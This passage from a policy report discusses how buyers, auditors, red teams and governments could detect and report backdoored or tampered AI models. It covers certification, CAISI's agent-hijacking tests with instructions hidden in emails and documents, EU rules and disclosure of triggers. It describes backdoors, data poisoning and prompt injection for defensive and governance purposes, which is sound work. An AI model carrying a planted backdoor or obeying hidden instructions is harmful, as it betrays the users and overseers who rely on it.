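Buyers also have no common standard for what a model must pass. One buyer may accept a model after a malware scan and another after two weeks of test prompts, and both may call it "checked". A buyer who finds a backdoor has no agreed place to report it, so the next company to download the model may have to find it independently.

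### Who should do the checking

Semgrep argues that AI needs trusted third parties to check models. Software buyers can already rely on code auditors, penetration testers and the CVE programme, which gives publicly known software flaws a common identifier. For AI, Semgrep says developers will have to let outsiders validate the data, filtering and training behind a model. It doesn't think benchmarks can replace this, because a developer can easily fine-tune a model to pass them.

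Reese and colleagues call for dedicated red teams or a certification body. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission and reports the weaknesses it finds, while a certification body tells buyers whether a system passed its tests. Red teams are easier to justify today because finding one backdoor is useful even if the team misses others. Buyers can't put much trust in a certificate unless they know how often the tests behind it fail.

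Red teams and certifiers would both need test models. Researchers who study secret loyalties have proposed building and sharing models with known loyalties, under rules for responsible disclosure, so that others can test existing defences on them. They also want governments to get their evaluation tools from someone other than the developer of the model being tested, since an insider who can tamper with a model may be able to tamper with the tools too. TrojAI, a public programme, has already paid for a large collection of test models, although few were large language models.

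Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers a much wider field. Its priorities for open-weight models mostly concern people who misuse a model rather than people who secretly alter one for others to use. One priority, developing tools to trace where a harmful model came from, would help with both problems.

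The Consensus also observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This is true of malicious files, which buyers can largely avoid by choosing safer formats, but less true of backdoors in weights, because the methods for finding them are still unreliable.

### A plan for developers and the US government

Banerjee and Aarne make the most detailed proposals. The table shows the main measures they want developers to take, apart from those covered in earlier sections, and what they say about the costs.

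| Area | What developers would do | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | Regularly compare the hashes of running models with approved ones, require several people to approve each release, and log who approved it and what they tested | Many of these measures slow down work |
| Data auditing | Log every change to the data, search it for hidden patterns, and trace bad behaviour back to examples | Filters that catch most poison also discard clean data |
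| Model auditing | Run black-box and white-box tests on every saved version, and keep signed records of each | Thorough audits of the largest models take a lot of computing |

One of four actions recommended to the US government is a programme of red-team exercises. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems, and private security firms would try to sabotage or subvert its models. The firms would work on replicas, because an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars' worth of computing. One or two developers would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, the exercises could become mandatory for leading developers with large federal contracts.

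The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked military networks using only publicly available tools. It exposed serious weaknesses and contributed to the later creation of US Cyber Command. The results of the AI exercises would be classified, and participating companies would receive anonymised lessons. Classification would keep the results from attackers, but buyers would learn nothing about any particular model.

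The government's standards agency, NIST, would also write voluntary security standards with three levels, each based on the attacker a developer has to withstand:

- about ten professionals with up to $1 million
- about 100 people with up to $10 million, working for a year
- 1,000 people with close to $1 billion, working for several years

These figures are the attackers' budgets, and Banerjee and Aarne don't estimate what their own recommendations would cost the government. For research, they ask for three new programme managers at agencies such as IARPA. One would work on detecting altered models, another on securing the infrastructure, and the third on ways to use a model safely even if someone may have altered it. Their fourth recommendation is a centre for sharing information about attacks.

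The plan covers only the most advanced models, to spare small developers the expense. This limit is reasonable for a plan about national security, but it would exclude Larkfield's model. The company would benefit only indirectly, through better detectors or a better-protected base model.

### What government testers have published

The mandate of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, includes assessing "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name.

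Its detailed reports from 2026 don't show how it does this. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the weights of a leading Chinese model from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It tested the model's general and cyber capabilities, its safeguards, and its resistance to agent hijacking, but the report doesn't mention a search for a planted backdoor. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities and related safeguards. The centre may do other work that it doesn't publish.

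In its hijacking test of GLM-5.2, CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, then checked whether the model carried them out. None of the publicly available attacks it tried succeeded. This shows that the model resists certain instructions from strangers, but provides little evidence about whether someone planted a backdoor in training.

CAISI also found in an earlier evaluation that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese, but censorship is much easier to find than a backdoor.

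The centre already runs the weights on its own machines, so it could also try Microsoft's scanner or read the model's internal activity there. Even a negative result would be useful if the centre published the method and the method's detection rate on test models of similar size. NIST also lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. If that evaluation included tests for tampering, suppliers would have a commercial reason to cooperate.

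### Which duties are in force

The EU AI Act has the firmest rules. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests. They must also protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can now enforce them.

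The Act doesn't specifically require these providers to search for backdoors or hire an outside tester. A voluntary code of practice calls for signatories to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and to check training data for signs of tampering.

Larkfield's group probably has none of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples uses a tiny fraction of that.

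The Act also requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to have suitable protection against poisoned data and tampered pre-trained components. This requirement was originally due to apply to many of these systems from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so companies that build them may need to check which date now applies. A freight company's coding assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

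In the United States, NIST's guidance and CAISI's testing agreements with companies are voluntary. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommends confirming the integrity of training and fine-tuning data before use.

### The Paris Call and Amodei's proposal

In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), committing to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, supported by shared technical standards and tools. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). Hugging Face also signed, which could matter for downloaded models because a hub can apply a standard to thousands of publishers at once.

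The Paris Call promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that every leading developer should hire one or more outside evaluators, who would publish their own assessment of the developer's tests and risk reports. Anthropic says this goes beyond what California and New York law require.

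Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes placing evaluators inside AI companies and giving the government power to block risky training. The proposal isn't mainly about tampering, but these evaluators could see training records and approval logs, which outside buyers can't get.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers, so expensive requirements could protect them from smaller competitors. This concern is serious if the rules cover everyone who publishes a model, but weaker if they cover only a few companies with the most advanced models, although those companies could still try to shape the tests in their favor.

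### Arguments about certification

If 1,000 companies each spent two weeks checking the same model, they would spend about 40 years of working time in total. A certification body could spend one year on the model, do a much better job, and still save most of that effort. It could also read confidential training data under an agreement that a developer would never offer to 1,000 customers.

The developer would probably pay for the audit, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient. An auditor who finds problems may not get the next contract, so banning payments that depend on the result wouldn't solve this. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and the certification body could assign auditors and pay them from it. The body could also secretly include altered test models among an auditor's assignments. If an auditor found only 5 of 20, buyers would know not to rely on its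 certificates.

A developer could also replace the certified model a week later, so a certificate should list the hashes of the weights, chat template and other files the auditor examined, and apply only to versions that match. For a minor update, the auditor could compare the new weights with the certified ones and concentrate on what changed. Every update would still need some examination, which developers who release new versions every few weeks may find too slow.

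The lack of reliable tests is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a regulatory plan from OpenAI, arguing that its measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessor institutions are much less developed than its legal structure. No auditor today could know enough to certify a model as "free of backdoors". Such a certificate might even make buyers less safe if it led them to drop other precautions, such as withholding passwords from the model.

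A certificate could instead make narrower claims that an auditor can support. It could confirm that the files are signed, the training records are complete, and certain tests found nothing. It could also list each test's detection rate on models of similar size. This would be useful now, and the certification body could add better tests later. The body should also keep some test models secret, as TrojAI did, so that developers can't tune their detectors to them.

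Small publishers may not be able to afford even a limited audit. The group behind Larkfield's model gives its work away, so if a hub required a $20,000 certificate, the group might stop publishing or move to a site with no checks. Exempting small publishers would avoid this, but it would also exempt many models from the publishers that buyers know least about.

A compromise would be to ask every publisher to sign its files and name the base model, and to have the hub automatically compare the two models' weights. Full audits could be reserved for models that are widely used or have access to sensitive systems, with large users sharing the cost. Larkfield's model might never qualify for a full audit, but the company would have better information when it starts its own check.

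### Reporting an altered model

The system for reporting software flaws is designed for makers who are honest and want to fix the problem. A researcher usually tells the maker privately, gives them time to fix the flaw, and then publishes the details. If a model has been tampered with, whoever released it may be the attacker, and a private warning would give them time to remove the evidence.

| | Software flaw | Altered model |
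|---|---|---|
| What the report identifies | A product and its affected versions | File hashes, the base model and any known derivatives |
| Typical evidence | A failure that others can reproduce | Test prompts, settings and success rates, compared with the base model |
| Who should hear first | The software's maker | The hub and the base model's developer |
| Usual remedy | A patch | Withdrawing the model or returning to an earlier one |

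Altered models are especially hard to track when people make new models from them. If 200 people had compressed Larkfield's model or merged it with others, each copy would have a different hash and might still contain the backdoor. A report about the model would have to prompt a search for all the models derived from it, which is only possible if publishers name their base models.

Other users need the backdoor's trigger to test their own copies of the model, but anyone who knows it could activate the backdoor in systems that still run the model. The organisation that receives the report could first share the trigger with hubs and known users, then publish it once most of them have stopped using the model. It should also distinguish between suspected problems, reproduced problems and proven tampering, so that a natural trojan doesn't damage an innocent publisher's reputation.

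No established public system does all this for models. Hubs can remove malicious repositories, and the EU requires reports of serious incidents involving the largest models. The Paris Call includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Leading developers exchange information through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Banerjee and Aarne note that it lacks government participation and the necessary legal protection. They want the Department of Homeland Security to run a sharing centre and assure companies that exchanging details of attacks such as data poisoning won't break competition law.

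The proposed members are five leading AI developers, four cloud companies and the national security agencies. The list omits model hubs, the obvious place to act on a report about a downloaded model. Adding Hugging Face would help, as would a way for ordinary users to submit reports.

Removing a model from a hub doesn't warn people who already have it. A public list of hashes of models confirmed to be altered would let Larkfield's pipeline check its installed files every day with almost no extra work.
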